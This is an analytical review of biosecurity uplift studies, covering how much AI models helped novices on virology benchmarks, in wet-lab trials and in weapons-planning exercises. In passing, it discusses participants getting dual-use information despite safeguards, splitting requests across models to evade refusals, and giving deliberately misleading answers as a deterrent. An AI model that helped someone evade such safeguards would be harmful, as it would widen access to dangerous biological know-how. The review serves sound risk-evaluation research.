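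Training can reduce a multi-turn weakness, so one found in one model may be gone in the next. When Graf and colleagues trained a small open model on 10,000 artificial conversations, its score on this comparison rose from 30.1% to 42.9%.

Models also have difficulty when users change their minds. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested models including GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.5 with users who added details, revised them or switched to a different request. Accuracy was up to about 30% lower than with a single message, and fell most in search and software tasks. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro reported an out-of-date price after the user had revised it several times, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were steadier. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) also found that frontier models did worse than on matched single-message versions of the same tasks, and that these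 losses could persist or deepen as conversations grew longer.

Web search or a document library doesn't necessarily prevent a model from doing worse in conversation. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models on questions that require several facts, using different systems to look them up. Every system improved the answers, but all still did worse on average when the question arrived in pieces. The best system on complete questions lost the most, so the single-turn ranking was a poor guide to which system's performance would drop least in conversation.

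In *ToolTurns* (2026), one of the most recent tests, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up. This drop is weaker evidence than it appears, because the automated judge didn't see tool results from earlier in the conversation and may have marked down answers that correctly reused them. *ToolTurns* doesn't claim that conversation itself caused the drop.

Conversation can also help models give users the information they need. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) simulated users with harmless aims whose first question was easy to misread. Of 14 models, 13 covered more of the needed information when users explained what they wanted later in the conversation than when they explained it in the first message. The scoring somewhat favours conversation, because a fact counted if it appeared in any of several replies, while the single-message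 version had only one reply.

None of these studies tested dual-use work, and most of them compare a complete request with the same request split across several messages. In a long project, the user learns much of the useful information only when an attempt fails, so she couldn't have included it in her first message. Conversation may therefore make individual replies less accurate but still leave the user better off. She can also limit the loss of accuracy by starting a new session with everything she has learned, which brings her closer to the complete, well-written question a benchmark would use.

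## What happened when novices had up to 13 hours with several models?

Zhang and colleagues gave biology novices hours with several models at once and compared them with novices who had only the web. The novices with models did better on seven of eight sets of tasks. The exception was the only task with a 13-hour limit, where novices without models scored slightly higher. On several of the other sets, the best model working alone beat the novices with models, so the novices evidently weren't getting as much out of the models as they could have.

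Scale AI ran the study with SecureBio and researchers from Oxford and Berkeley, and published it in February 2026. The main models available to participants came out in the first half of 2025, and current models are much more capable.

### How the study worked

Fifty-seven people took part. Ten of them, mostly from the arts and social sciences, worked through six sets of questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without models from one task to the next, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without models, and most did just one of four coding and design tasks.

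Participants qualified as novices based on their own descriptions of their backgrounds. One mentioned past wet-lab work in the notes for a task, so the label was not entirely accurate. Some were new to biology but had experience testing language models or writing prompts.

| Task set | What participants had to produce | Time limit | Tasks | People per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Every true statement about a virology problem | 1.5 hours | 60 | 2 |
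| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | Every true statement about practical work with pathogens | 1.5 hours | 40 | 2 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | Every true statement about laboratory techniques | 1.5 hours | 40 | 2 |
| LAB-Bench | One option from a list | 1.5 hours | 28 | 2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | An answer to a question at the edge of expert knowledge | 4 hours | 18 | 1 |
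| World Class Biology | Short written answers, in up to five parts | 6 hours | 20 | 2 |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (ABC-Bench) | Code that solves a biology problem | 5 hours | 3 | 15 |
| Long-Form Virology | A design, in six parts | 13 hours | 1 | 15 |

Novices had two hours to read a scientific paper, one hour for the first part of the task and up to two hours for each of the other five parts. Of the 210 tasks in the study, 168 had a 90-minute limit, so most of the evidence comes from sessions no longer than that.

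People in the treatment group could use Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other models in any combination. Once an hour they could also use Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the study, and only 11% of participants used it. Since everyone in the treatment group had several models, the study can't show whether having several helps more than having one.

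Every 30 minutes, participants submitted their best guess and rated their confidence from 1 to 100. They stopped when time ran out, or earlier if they decided they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint.

### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

After a statistical adjustment, novices with models were right just over 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those without, or about 3.4 times as often. The paper's summary states that they were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

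Accuracies of exactly 5% and 17% would give an odds ratio of 3.9, and rounding in the percentages can explain the difference from 4.16. If the control group's true accuracy was exactly 5%, the confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy with models of between 12% and 27%.

Some readers have mistaken the odds ratio for a ratio of accuracies. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, reports that novices with models were roughly four times more accurate. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post drafted with the help of AI models, points out that the multiplier looks less impressive next to the two percentages, because 17% is still a low level of competence.

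That criticism is right about the arithmetic, but 17% looks worse than it is because three of the task sets use VCT's all-or-nothing scoring. For these, Zhang and colleagues also counted how many options a participant would have to add or remove to reach the right answer. If the right answer is "A, D", then "A" is one change away and "B, C" is four changes away, although both score zero. By this measure, too, people with models were closer to the right answer at every checkpoint.

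The paper's text gives the following scores, in per cent. A dash marks a score that the text leaves out.

| Task | Novices without models | Novices with models | Experts without models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 | – |
| HPCT | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 | 41.1 (average) |
| MBCT | – | 25.3 | 32.5 | 49.2 |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2 | – | 63.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8 | – | 10.7 (average), 21.1 (best) |
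| ABC-Bench, gene-fragment task | 16.7 | 77.8 | – | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2 | 53.4 | – | – |

### How solid are the gains?

The largest gain was on the gene-fragment task, which had the least data. Fifteen people attempted it, and the scores of 77.8% and 16.7% are consistent with 7 of 9 people succeeding with models and 1 of 6 without. If those are the real counts and models made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. If one fewer person in the model group had succeeded, the figure would be about 12%, which most researchers would not count as evidence of a difference.

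Participants with models also did better on a second ABC-Bench task, which involved simulated laboratory equipment. Nobody in either group scored above zero on the third task, so a floor effect would have hidden any benefit from the models.

The gains on VCT and HPCT are more convincing because they come from 100 questions, and a few lucky answers couldn't produce them. But they depend on the same ten people, who did all the work on six of the eight task sets. Each person worked both with and without models, which removes the effect of differences in general ability, but ten people may not be typical in how well they use a chatbot.

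Participants also knew which group they were in. After each task without models, the researchers asked what obstacles a model might have helped with. Someone who answers that question dozens of times may start to put less effort into tasks without a model, which would inflate the measured uplift. Pay didn't depend on performance. Zhang and colleagues cite this as a reason to think the control group didn't cheat, but it also gave everyone less reason to persist than a real attacker would have.

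### Did the novices really beat experts?

The study reports that novices with models outscored experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores, but the terms of the comparison favoured the novices.

The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on VCT, HPCT and MBCT. The experts could use any resource except language models and colleagues. On VCT the novices led by only 5.5 points, and experts could plausibly have closed that gap with another hour. The 30-minute checkpoint would give a fairer comparison, since by then the novices had spent about as much time as the experts were allowed.

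Extra time doesn't fully explain how well novices with models did, because novices without models had the same 90 minutes and scored 5.1% on VCT, less than a quarter of the experts' score. On this kind of question, a novice with models and plenty of time can probably do about as well as a hurried expert without models. The study had no group of experts with models, so it can't show whether the gap between novices and experts would remain if both had them.

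### Why models often did better alone

On MBCT, novices with models scored 25.3%, while models alone scored 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 42.2% and 63.3%. The synergy ratios (the score of novices with models divided by the score of models alone) were therefore 0.51 and 0.67. A novice who pasted each question into the right chatbot and copied its answer would have outscored the average participant.

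Part of the gap comes from choosing the best model after seeing the scores. Suppose three models score 30%, 40% and 50% on a test. A novice who doesn't know which is best and copies from one at random will average 40%, 10 points below the best model. Zhang and colleagues present the MBCT and LAB-Bench scores as examples of the best model beating everyone else, so those scores probably include some of this effect. It can't explain the whole gap, because the average model also beat the novices on most of the task sets.

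Participants probably also rejected right answers. If a model is right 49.2% of the time, and a novice rejects half of its right answers and corrects 2% of its wrong ones, the novice would score 24.6% + 1.0%, or 25.6%, almost exactly the score on MBCT. The rejection and correction rates are invented, but they show how easily rejecting right answers could lead to that score.

Most participants checked the models' answers. One person working on a VCT question found that Claude and Gemini gave contradictory answers about one of the statements, and searched the web to settle it. Checking like this may prevent a bad mistake in a real project, but it doesn't raise the score when the novice accepts the wrong model's answer.

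Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better, and concluded that novices trusted them too little. It is uncertain whether deferring caused the better results. People may defer when several models agree and the answer looks clear, which is also when models are most often right. If so, telling everyone to defer on every question might help less than the correlation suggests.

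On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, novices with models scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is particularly valuable on open-ended questions, but the evidence is thin. A score of 27.8% fits 5 right answers out of 18, and with so few questions the true rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 51%. The researchers also stopped collecting data on this exam early because a few participants had found questions from it online. It's doubtful how open-ended the task was, since one table in the paper lists the exam as multiple-choice while another part describes its answers as short written ones.

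The study's design is a more general reason to be cautious about the models' advantage. Most of the tasks were benchmark questions, which a novice could paste whole into the chat, and novices got no feedback on whether their answers worked. The study lengthened the session but kept most of the conditions that make a benchmark easy for a model working alone.

### What did people use the models for?

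After each task, participants with access to models named the kind of help they had found most useful. The most common answer was explaining concepts (35%), followed by finding information (25%). Only 12% chose error detection.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from their statistical analysis, however, that error correction may account for more of the improvement than explanations do. They used a language model to mark features such as frustration or the correction of a serious mistake in participants' notes, with each participant's group hidden. Access to models increased the share of responses with a major correction by an estimated 37 percentage points, but made no significant difference to how often people did their own research or worked out their own explanations.

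A 37-point rise in the share of responses with a major correction would be good evidence that iteration helps, but the estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from about 6 to 67 points. Although the paper warns against using its simple counts to compare the groups, a rise that large is also surprising when only 17% of the treatment group and 10% of the control group ever recorded a major correction.

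The results on mood have the same problem. The analysis finds that models made people feel more overwhelmed, but in the simple counts, the share of people who ever seemed overwhelmed was twice as large in the control group as in the group with models. Participants' own ratings also suggest that tasks felt easier with models.

### What the checkpoints show about time

Novices' scores rose over time with models on most task sets, including HPCT, World Class Biology and the gene-fragment task, but hardly changed without models. Scale AI says the advantage of having models often grew as people spent longer on a task.

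These curves are the study's only evidence on duration. No group was limited to a short session with the models, so a long session can be compared only with its own earlier stages. An answer at the 30-minute checkpoint also differs somewhat from what someone would submit with only 30 minutes to work. A person who expects another hour may spend the first half-hour reading instead of asking for an answer immediately, as someone in a hurry would.

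The curves for most of the tasks are also short. A 90-minute limit allows three checkpoints, and the last one coincides with the deadline.

The stopping rule creates another difficulty, because participants decided for themselves when they were no longer making progress. If the later points on a curve leave out people who have finished, the curve can rise or fall just because of who is still working. Suppose ten people are working on a question and four have the right answer at 30 minutes, so the average is 40%. Five people then stop, including one with the right answer. Three of the remaining five are right, so the average among people still working is now 60%, although nobody has changed an answer.

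Extra time may still help novices without a model, even though the control curves are flat. Many of the questions were far too hard for a novice with a search engine, and scores near zero make a trend hard to see. One participant without models worked through a whole video course to understand a computing method used in one of the tasks, and five hours may have been too short for that effort to help.

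Scale AI also writes that the largest gaps appear on longer, more complex tasks. The gene-fragment task fits this, with a five-hour limit and a gap of 61 points, but another ABC-Bench task had the same limit and no gap. The 90-minute HPCT questions produced a gap of 31 points, and the longest task produced no gap in the models' favour. These tasks also differ in subject, format and scoring, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of time.

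### Confidence grew faster than accuracy

People with models were more confident than people without them at every checkpoint, and most of their ratings were near the top of the scale. But even at 100% confidence, their average score was about 45%, compared with about 35% for people without models.

Zhang and colleagues describe the treatment group as better calibrated, meaning that their confidence was closer to their real accuracy. This is true at a given level of confidence, but partly because they got more questions right. Better calibration can also hide a rise in the number of confident mistakes. For example, if people with models were certain about 60 answers out of 100 and people without models were certain about 20, then at the scores above, the first group would make 33 mistakes while certain and the second group would make 13.

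A confident mistake could do much more harm in a long project than in a test that ends with an answer, where it loses one mark, because someone who is certain has no reason to go back and check. Confidence also affects how long people keep working, since a participant who thinks she has finished will see no further progress to make. The checkpoints could show whether models made people stop too early, but the stopping rule makes it hard to distinguish this from real completion.

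### Why the 13-hour task showed no gain

Long-Form Virology required an expert-level design in six parts. People with models scored 53.4% on average and people without scored 58.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two groups did equally well on the first part. People with models did much better on the fourth, while people without did better on the second, third and fifth. The performance of people with models also declined slightly over time.

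The most likely reason is that the researchers gave everyone the key paper. Finding and recognising the right source can be a large part of a research task, and a model with wide knowledge should be good at it. Since participants already had the paper, they mostly had to read it carefully and apply it. One participant without a model wrote that the documentation for an unfamiliar file format was clear enough to follow, and that a model seemed less necessary for this task than for others.

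This explanation is plausible but untested, because no group attempted the task without the paper. Chance could also explain the result. With only 15 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit or moderate harm from using models.

The instructions for human participants also mistakenly left out one requirement in the final part, which accounted for three of the ten marking criteria. The researchers therefore marked people on the other seven, but marked models working alone on all ten. This makes the comparison between people and models unreliable. It doesn't explain why the two groups of people scored about the same, because both had the same faulty instructions.

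Two of the four models that Zhang and colleagues tested alone on this task refused most or all of the requests, and each refusal counted as zero. The novices with models scored higher than the average of the four, but that average partly reflects how often the models refused.

### What 89.6% says about safeguards

According to the paper's summary, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. That percentage can't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that current safety measures "hardly even mitigate" such use.

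The language model that read participants' notes labeled 10.4% of cases as including complaints about safety filters and refusals. The other 89.6% include people who never met a refusal, people who met one and didn't mention it, and people whose questions would never have triggered a safety filter. The researchers asked participants to describe moments when a model was unhelpful or frustrating, but didn't ask specifically about refusals.

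The denominator is also odd. The treatment group's percentages all fit counts out of 77, so 89.6% would mean 69 out of 77, yet only 57 people took part in the whole study. Perhaps the researchers counted some people once for each task set they worked on. If so, 89.6% is a share of people's experiences with particular task sets, and the same person could be counted more than once.

A separate label for when a language model refused a request also casts doubt on the method. It appears in 24.7% of cases with models and 22.1% of cases without, although people in the control group had no model that could refuse them. Perhaps they wrote that they weren't allowed to use one, and the model assigning the labels misclassified this as a refusal. With so many apparent false positives, the labels are a poor measure of how often safeguards hindered participants.

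Direct evidence should exist, because the study's platform recorded every message except those to Deep Research. These records could show how often each model refused and what participants did next, but the paper doesn't report this. *Novice Uplift?* makes a similar complaint about the use of several models. Zhang and colleagues justify their design partly by the risk that people will split a harmful project between models to avoid safeguards, but they don't report whether participants switched models after a refusal or divided their questions among models. They mainly describe participants comparing answers, which has nothing to do with avoiding safeguards.

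The blog post also argues that the lack of complaints about other task sets is unsurprising because only Long-Form Virology was likely to trigger safeguards. This is somewhat overstated, since VCT and HPCT both cover practical work with dangerous organisms. But many of the other questions were about ordinary laboratory methods, so a low rate of complaints across all eight sets is weak evidence about the few requests that would matter most.

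Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers may deter misuse better than refusals, because a refusal prompts people to look elsewhere. Scale AI repeats the idea, and *Novice Uplift?* presents it as the study's most useful finding. It remains a hypothesis, because no group received deliberately misleading answers. The novices' many confident mistakes suggest that they would often fail to notice such answers. But legitimate researchers whose requests looked suspicious would also receive some of them, and might not notice either.

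### From good answers to real-world harm

Zhang and colleagues infer that more people could now obtain the knowledge needed to attempt misuse. The gains on VCT and HPCT support part of this, because those questions are about solving practical problems and novices with only a search engine could rarely answer them. The gains don't show that the same people could use the answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question how the results carry over to a physical laboratory.

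*From Protocol to Pipette* argues that the mental obstacles to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. It also describes a case this study doesn't cover, in which a novice designs an experiment with a model's help and trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. Manual skill would then matter less and the quality of the design more. The part of the study closest to a complete design was Long-Form Virology, where models gave novices no measurable help.

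## Do weeks of AI help make novices better at laboratory work?

A novice who finds the right answer at a computer can still fail at the laboratory bench. The research nonprofit Active Site tested how much AI models help with laboratory work in an eight-week study of 153 novices in the summer of 2025. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. People with models did slightly better on most individual tasks, so a modest benefit from the models of that time is plausible, but a large one is unlikely.

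### How the trial worked

The tasks modelled reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus that can't copy itself. The other two were a warm-up in accurate pipetting and measuring an amount of RNA. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the researchers kept the tasks separate and used unrelated, low-risk materials. Even the people who completed all three core tasks therefore hadn't carried one project from start to finish.

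Participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to work with models and 76 to work without them. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

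Everyone could use search engines, YouTube and scientific papers, and could read forums but not post on them. The treatment group could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the usual safety classifiers. GPT-5 became available with about two weeks left.

The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. After the study, the researchers changed one success criterion, cutting the required amount of virus to a fifth of the original target because participants had received so little starting material. They did this before learning who was in which group, so it shouldn't have favoured either one.

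### Four successes against five

The main result depends on the nine participants who completed all three core tasks, four with models (the treatment group) and five without (the control group). Two more successes in the treatment group would have put it ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points in the control group's favour to 6.9 points in the treatment group's favour.

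That interval is wide, but it excludes the effect that most forecasters expected. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result before it was known. The median forecast was 12% success without models and 27% with them, a rise of 15 points. The trial's designers had assumed a larger rise, from 19% to 40%, when they chose the number of participants.

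Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, with median forecasts of 8% for novices without AI and 16% for novices with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Their main mistake was to overestimate novices in general, since they predicted a smaller relative benefit from AI than the superforecasters did (a ratio of 1.3 compared with 2).

The result changed forecasters' estimates of risk only slightly. Parry and colleagues also asked them for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that would kill at least 100,000 people or cost $1 trillion. Among the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the result, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

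### Where people with models did better

Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives the success rates for each task. The ratios and 95% confidence intervals below come from the full paper.

| Task | Without models | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
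| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. The evidence is strongest for cell culture (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded at cell culture with models and 63% without (P = 0.025). But both tests are one-sided, meaning they look only for a benefit, and two-sided tests would roughly double the P values. The researchers also did not adjust for testing several tasks, so the cell culture result is suggestive at best.

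People with access to AI models also succeeded at cell culture sooner. Their median time to success was 31 days, compared with 45 for the control group, and they typically needed three attempts instead of four. The often-quoted six-day gain is an average over the whole study, including people who never succeeded. The other core tasks showed no clear difference in speed.

The treatment group lost its lead on the core tasks other than producing virus. Fourteen people with models and nine without produced enough virus, but only four of the 14 also completed the other two core tasks, compared with five of the nine. People needed living cells before they could start on the virus, so most of those who produced enough virus but didn't complete all three tasks probably hadn't completed cloning.

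### Progress through 22 steps

When a task is scored only on completion, someone who fails at the last step gets the same score as someone who never started. To measure partial progress, the researchers divided every task except pipetting into steps, 22 in all. The treatment group had a higher completion rate than the control group on every step except the final step of cloning.

Twenty-one out of 22 is weaker evidence than it seems because the steps aren't separate tests. Anyone who reaches step five has already been counted at the four steps before it, so a few fast participants could put one group ahead at every step. The researchers' statistical analysis avoids this problem by using only the furthest step each person reached. It gives an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

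The result also depends somewhat on which steps the researchers chose. Before the trial, they set one intermediate milestone for each task. The treatment group did better on three of the four milestones, but the groups tied on virus production, at about 13% each. The 22-step analysis used an easier threshold at a similar stage of that task.

### What the estimate of 1.4 means

Because there were so few successes on the harder tasks, the researchers also analysed all five tasks together, an approach they chose after seeing the data. The analysis allows for differences in skill between participants and assumes that access to AI models has a similar, though not identical, effect on each task. Results from tasks with many successes can then inform the estimates for tasks with few.

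On this analysis, people with models are 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. Given its assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that models help at all.

For the core sequence, the same analysis gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, even though the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate is above 1 because it draws on the four tasks where the treatment group did better. If models help with growing cells but not with cloning, drawing on those tasks makes the estimate for the whole sequence too high.

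The paper describes the likely benefit as modest, which is fair for the central estimate. But at the upper end of the interval, AI help would multiply the control group's 6.6% success rate by 2.35, to about 15.5%. Someone worried about rare but catastrophic misuse would care about that increase.

### What the logs and surveys show

Participants in the treatment group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so the small benefit can't be explained by people ignoring the models. But individual use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens over the study.

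Forty percent of the group apparently never uploaded an image, although a novice might find it easier to photograph unhealthy cells than to describe them. The true share may be lower, because the count leaves out images sent to Claude. Not knowing about the feature doesn't fully explain why people didn't upload images, since everyone had received four hours of training that covered image tools.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. This doesn't show that YouTube was more helpful than the models combined, because people in the treatment group could divide their votes among several models. The treatment group also used models more than any single website, but they kept going back to videos despite having unlimited access to the best chatbots.

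Between the second week and the eighth, people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that theirs were helping. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so general discouragement is unlikely to explain the difference.

The models' mistakes may partly explain the disappointing results. In the conversations, participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but cloning required the models to analyse DNA sequences and recommend specific materials, which they often did incorrectly. Participants with models first requested cloning materials sooner than the control group, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate.

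### What observers saw at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which observers watched what people did at the bench, which chat logs don't record. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce proinsulin, the substance from which the body makes insulin. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. The task took three days, and everyone was allowed two attempts.

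On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model completed all three days, compared with one of the five without. After two attempts, four people with the model and three without had done so. Chemical tests confirmed the product for three people with the model and two without. A difference of one person is no evidence of uplift. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the completion rates don't show what novices could do alone.

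While designing the study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could watch volunteers work and talk to them. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button, which caused considerable confusion. Some volunteers also found it hard to position the camera or disliked being interrupted by questions, and most ended up using text. A benchmark question about the same procedure wouldn't reveal mistakes like the one about the red button, because it wouldn't involve a particular machine.

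The final study used o1 with text only, and the invented buttons seemed to disappear, but the answers were so long and detailed that reading them slowed participants down. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should concentrate on how a model changes people's behaviour, and that looking for a statistically significant difference makes little sense. That is clearly right for ten people, but a safety team deciding whether a model crosses a threshold also needs to know how many more people succeed with its help.

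### Why was the benefit so small?

The pattern across tasks doesn't fit a purely physical bottleneck, although physical skill is the obvious explanation. *From Protocol to Pipette* takes the popularity of YouTube as a sign that people learn hands-on skills better from demonstrations than from text. Cell culture depends on careful handling and judging cell health by eye, but more than half of the control group managed it, and it showed the clearest gain from models. The treatment group's lead disappeared in cloning, where much of the trouble was wrong information.

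A floor effect certainly contributed to the main result. With success rates this low, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. But a floor effect can't explain why the gain in cell culture was only 14 points, because 55% of the control group succeeded and both groups had plenty of room to do better.

Participants may also have used the models poorly. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's authors, argues in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that people may be slow to learn to use them well. The trial's usage data can't settle this. Participants who used models more or uploaded more images were not detectably more likely to succeed at cell culture, but the estimates are imprecise, and people whose cells keep dying have more reason to ask questions. Randomly giving some participants much more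 training would be a better test.

The effect of weak incentives is harder to assess. Participants received hourly pay and a bonus "upon completion of the protocol", but it is unclear from the paper whether the bonus required successful results or just finishing the study. They attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, which suggests at least some persistence. They weren't allowed to study the tasks at home, though a determined attacker would. Both groups worked under these conditions, so the conditions would hide a benefit only if motivated people gained more from models than unmotivated people did. The trial didn't test that because it didn't vary the conditions.

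The models tested are also old by now, so the trial can't show how newer ones would perform. GPT-5 arrived too late for a useful comparison, since people who used it already had weeks of practice. The cloning results may go out of date first, because newer biology-specific systems mentioned in the paper make fewer errors in sequence analysis. Better cloning advice could greatly affect the core result. If all 14 people in the treatment group who produced the virus had also completed the other core tasks, the group's success rate would have been 18% instead of 5%.

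Of these explanations, the data most clearly support a floor effect in the core sequence, and they suggest that physical skill wasn't the only obstacle. They can't separate the effect of weak models from that of poor use, because a participant's result depends on both. The conversations could help distinguish the two. If a participant described the problem fully and still got a wrong DNA sequence, the error came from the model. If she left out something essential, a better user might have succeeded with the same model. The paper reports that wrong DNA sequences were frequent, but doesn't count how many followed an adequate question.

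### Is the gap really between computer and laboratory?

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. It contrasts the small effects in this trial with the much larger gains in silico. The ratio of success rates was about 3.4 in silico and an estimated 1.42 in the laboratory.

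But the two studies differ in much more than setting. Most of the in silico tasks were self-contained questions, while the laboratory trial required weeks of planning, choosing materials and recovering from failures. The one 13-hour design task in Zhang and colleagues' study also showed no benefit from models, although participants did it entirely on a computer. Much of the difficulty with cloning in the laboratory trial came from work that people could have done on paper.

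Models may therefore help novices more with short questions than with long projects, whether the work is done on paper or in a laboratory. Researchers could separate the effect of the work's length from that of its setting by having one group plan a laboratory task on paper and another carry it out, with only some people in each group using models.

The laboratory trial also can't show how much the weeks of access added, because no group had a model for just one afternoon and the available models changed during the study. Its clearest evidence about time is that the treatment group succeeded faster at cell culture and was still ahead at the end of the eight weeks.

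The small benefit and low success rates don't directly measure real-world risk. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or connect the tasks into one project, so a real attempt would be harder. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, ask other people for help and practise outside fixed hours.

### Newer models and more experienced people

No results from a wet-lab trial with 2026 models appear to be public. *Beam Model Technical Report* says that Reflection, the company behind the Beam model, is in the early stages of such trials. After the forecasters learned the 2025 result, they predicted that 7% of people with models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. These increases are small, and the forecasters may have overcorrected after badly overestimating the result of the first trial.

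METR explains that repeats are slow to appear because the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Righetti thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money, and proposes a new trial about every six months to check whether the benchmarks used for each release are still a good guide. That would work only if companies could tighten the safeguards on a model after releasing it, which they can't do once people have downloaded it to their own computers.

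There also appears to be no public wet-lab trial of people with substantial laboratory experience. The 2025 trial found no sign that prior biology experience changed how much AI helped with cell culture, but 84% of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point experience scale, so the comparison was mostly among novices.

People with some training may benefit from AI help before novices do, because they know which details to report, can recognise a bad answer and already have some of the manual skills. If so, a trial with novices would detect a dangerous level of help only after it had become available to biology graduates. The case for continuing to test novices is that there are far more of them, so even a small rise in their success rate could add many capable people. Trials with experienced participants are harder to run, partly because two people with the same degree can have very different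 skills. One solution is to have each person work both with and without a model, in random order, and compare the results.

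## What have weapons-planning trials lasting hours or days found?

Participants in planning trials spend hours or days writing a plan for making or using a weapon, without doing any laboratory work, and experts grade the plan. The first trials, published in 2024, found no clear benefit from AI models. People with newer models have written better plans, but in Anthropic's trials those plans still contained errors that would have made the plans fail. The largest study, by Amazon, covered four kinds of weapon and found a substantial gain for only one.

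### From a plan to a grade

A typical planning trial is a human uplift study in which all participants have the same goal and deadline. Experts score the plans against a rubric, ideally without knowing which participants had access to an AI model.

A plan can score highly and still not work. Suppose a bakery owner writes a 50-item plan for moving to a new building and gets 49 items right, but the building's wiring can't power her oven. She would score 98% on a rubric with one point per item, even though she couldn't bake. Some graders therefore also count critical failures, which are errors that would each make the whole plan fail.

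### Small effects in 2024

Gupta and colleagues summarise the early trials alongside their own. RAND's trial had 15 teams of several types, some with only the internet and others also with a model from the summer of 2023. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (P = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. But 15 teams are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

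In OpenAI's trial, 50 biology experts and 50 students had either GPT-4 and the internet or the internet alone. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but the gains were not statistically significant after a correction for testing many outcomes. Both trials used models that are now about three years old, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

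### Anthropic's trials with control groups

Most of the later trials come from Anthropic, which describes them in its system cards, the documents it publishes on each major model's abilities and safety. In the trial of Claude Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), the control group had basic internet resources, the other group also had Claude without its safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Gupta and colleagues report that participants with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those with the less capable Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high.

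Anthropic later gave a more specialised task to better-qualified people. Biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a virus by a method that was already public. The rubric had 96 points and 18 possible critical failures. Anthropic compares three models in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview:

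| Model | People with the model | People with only the internet | Days over which the 16 hours were spread | Average critical failures with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
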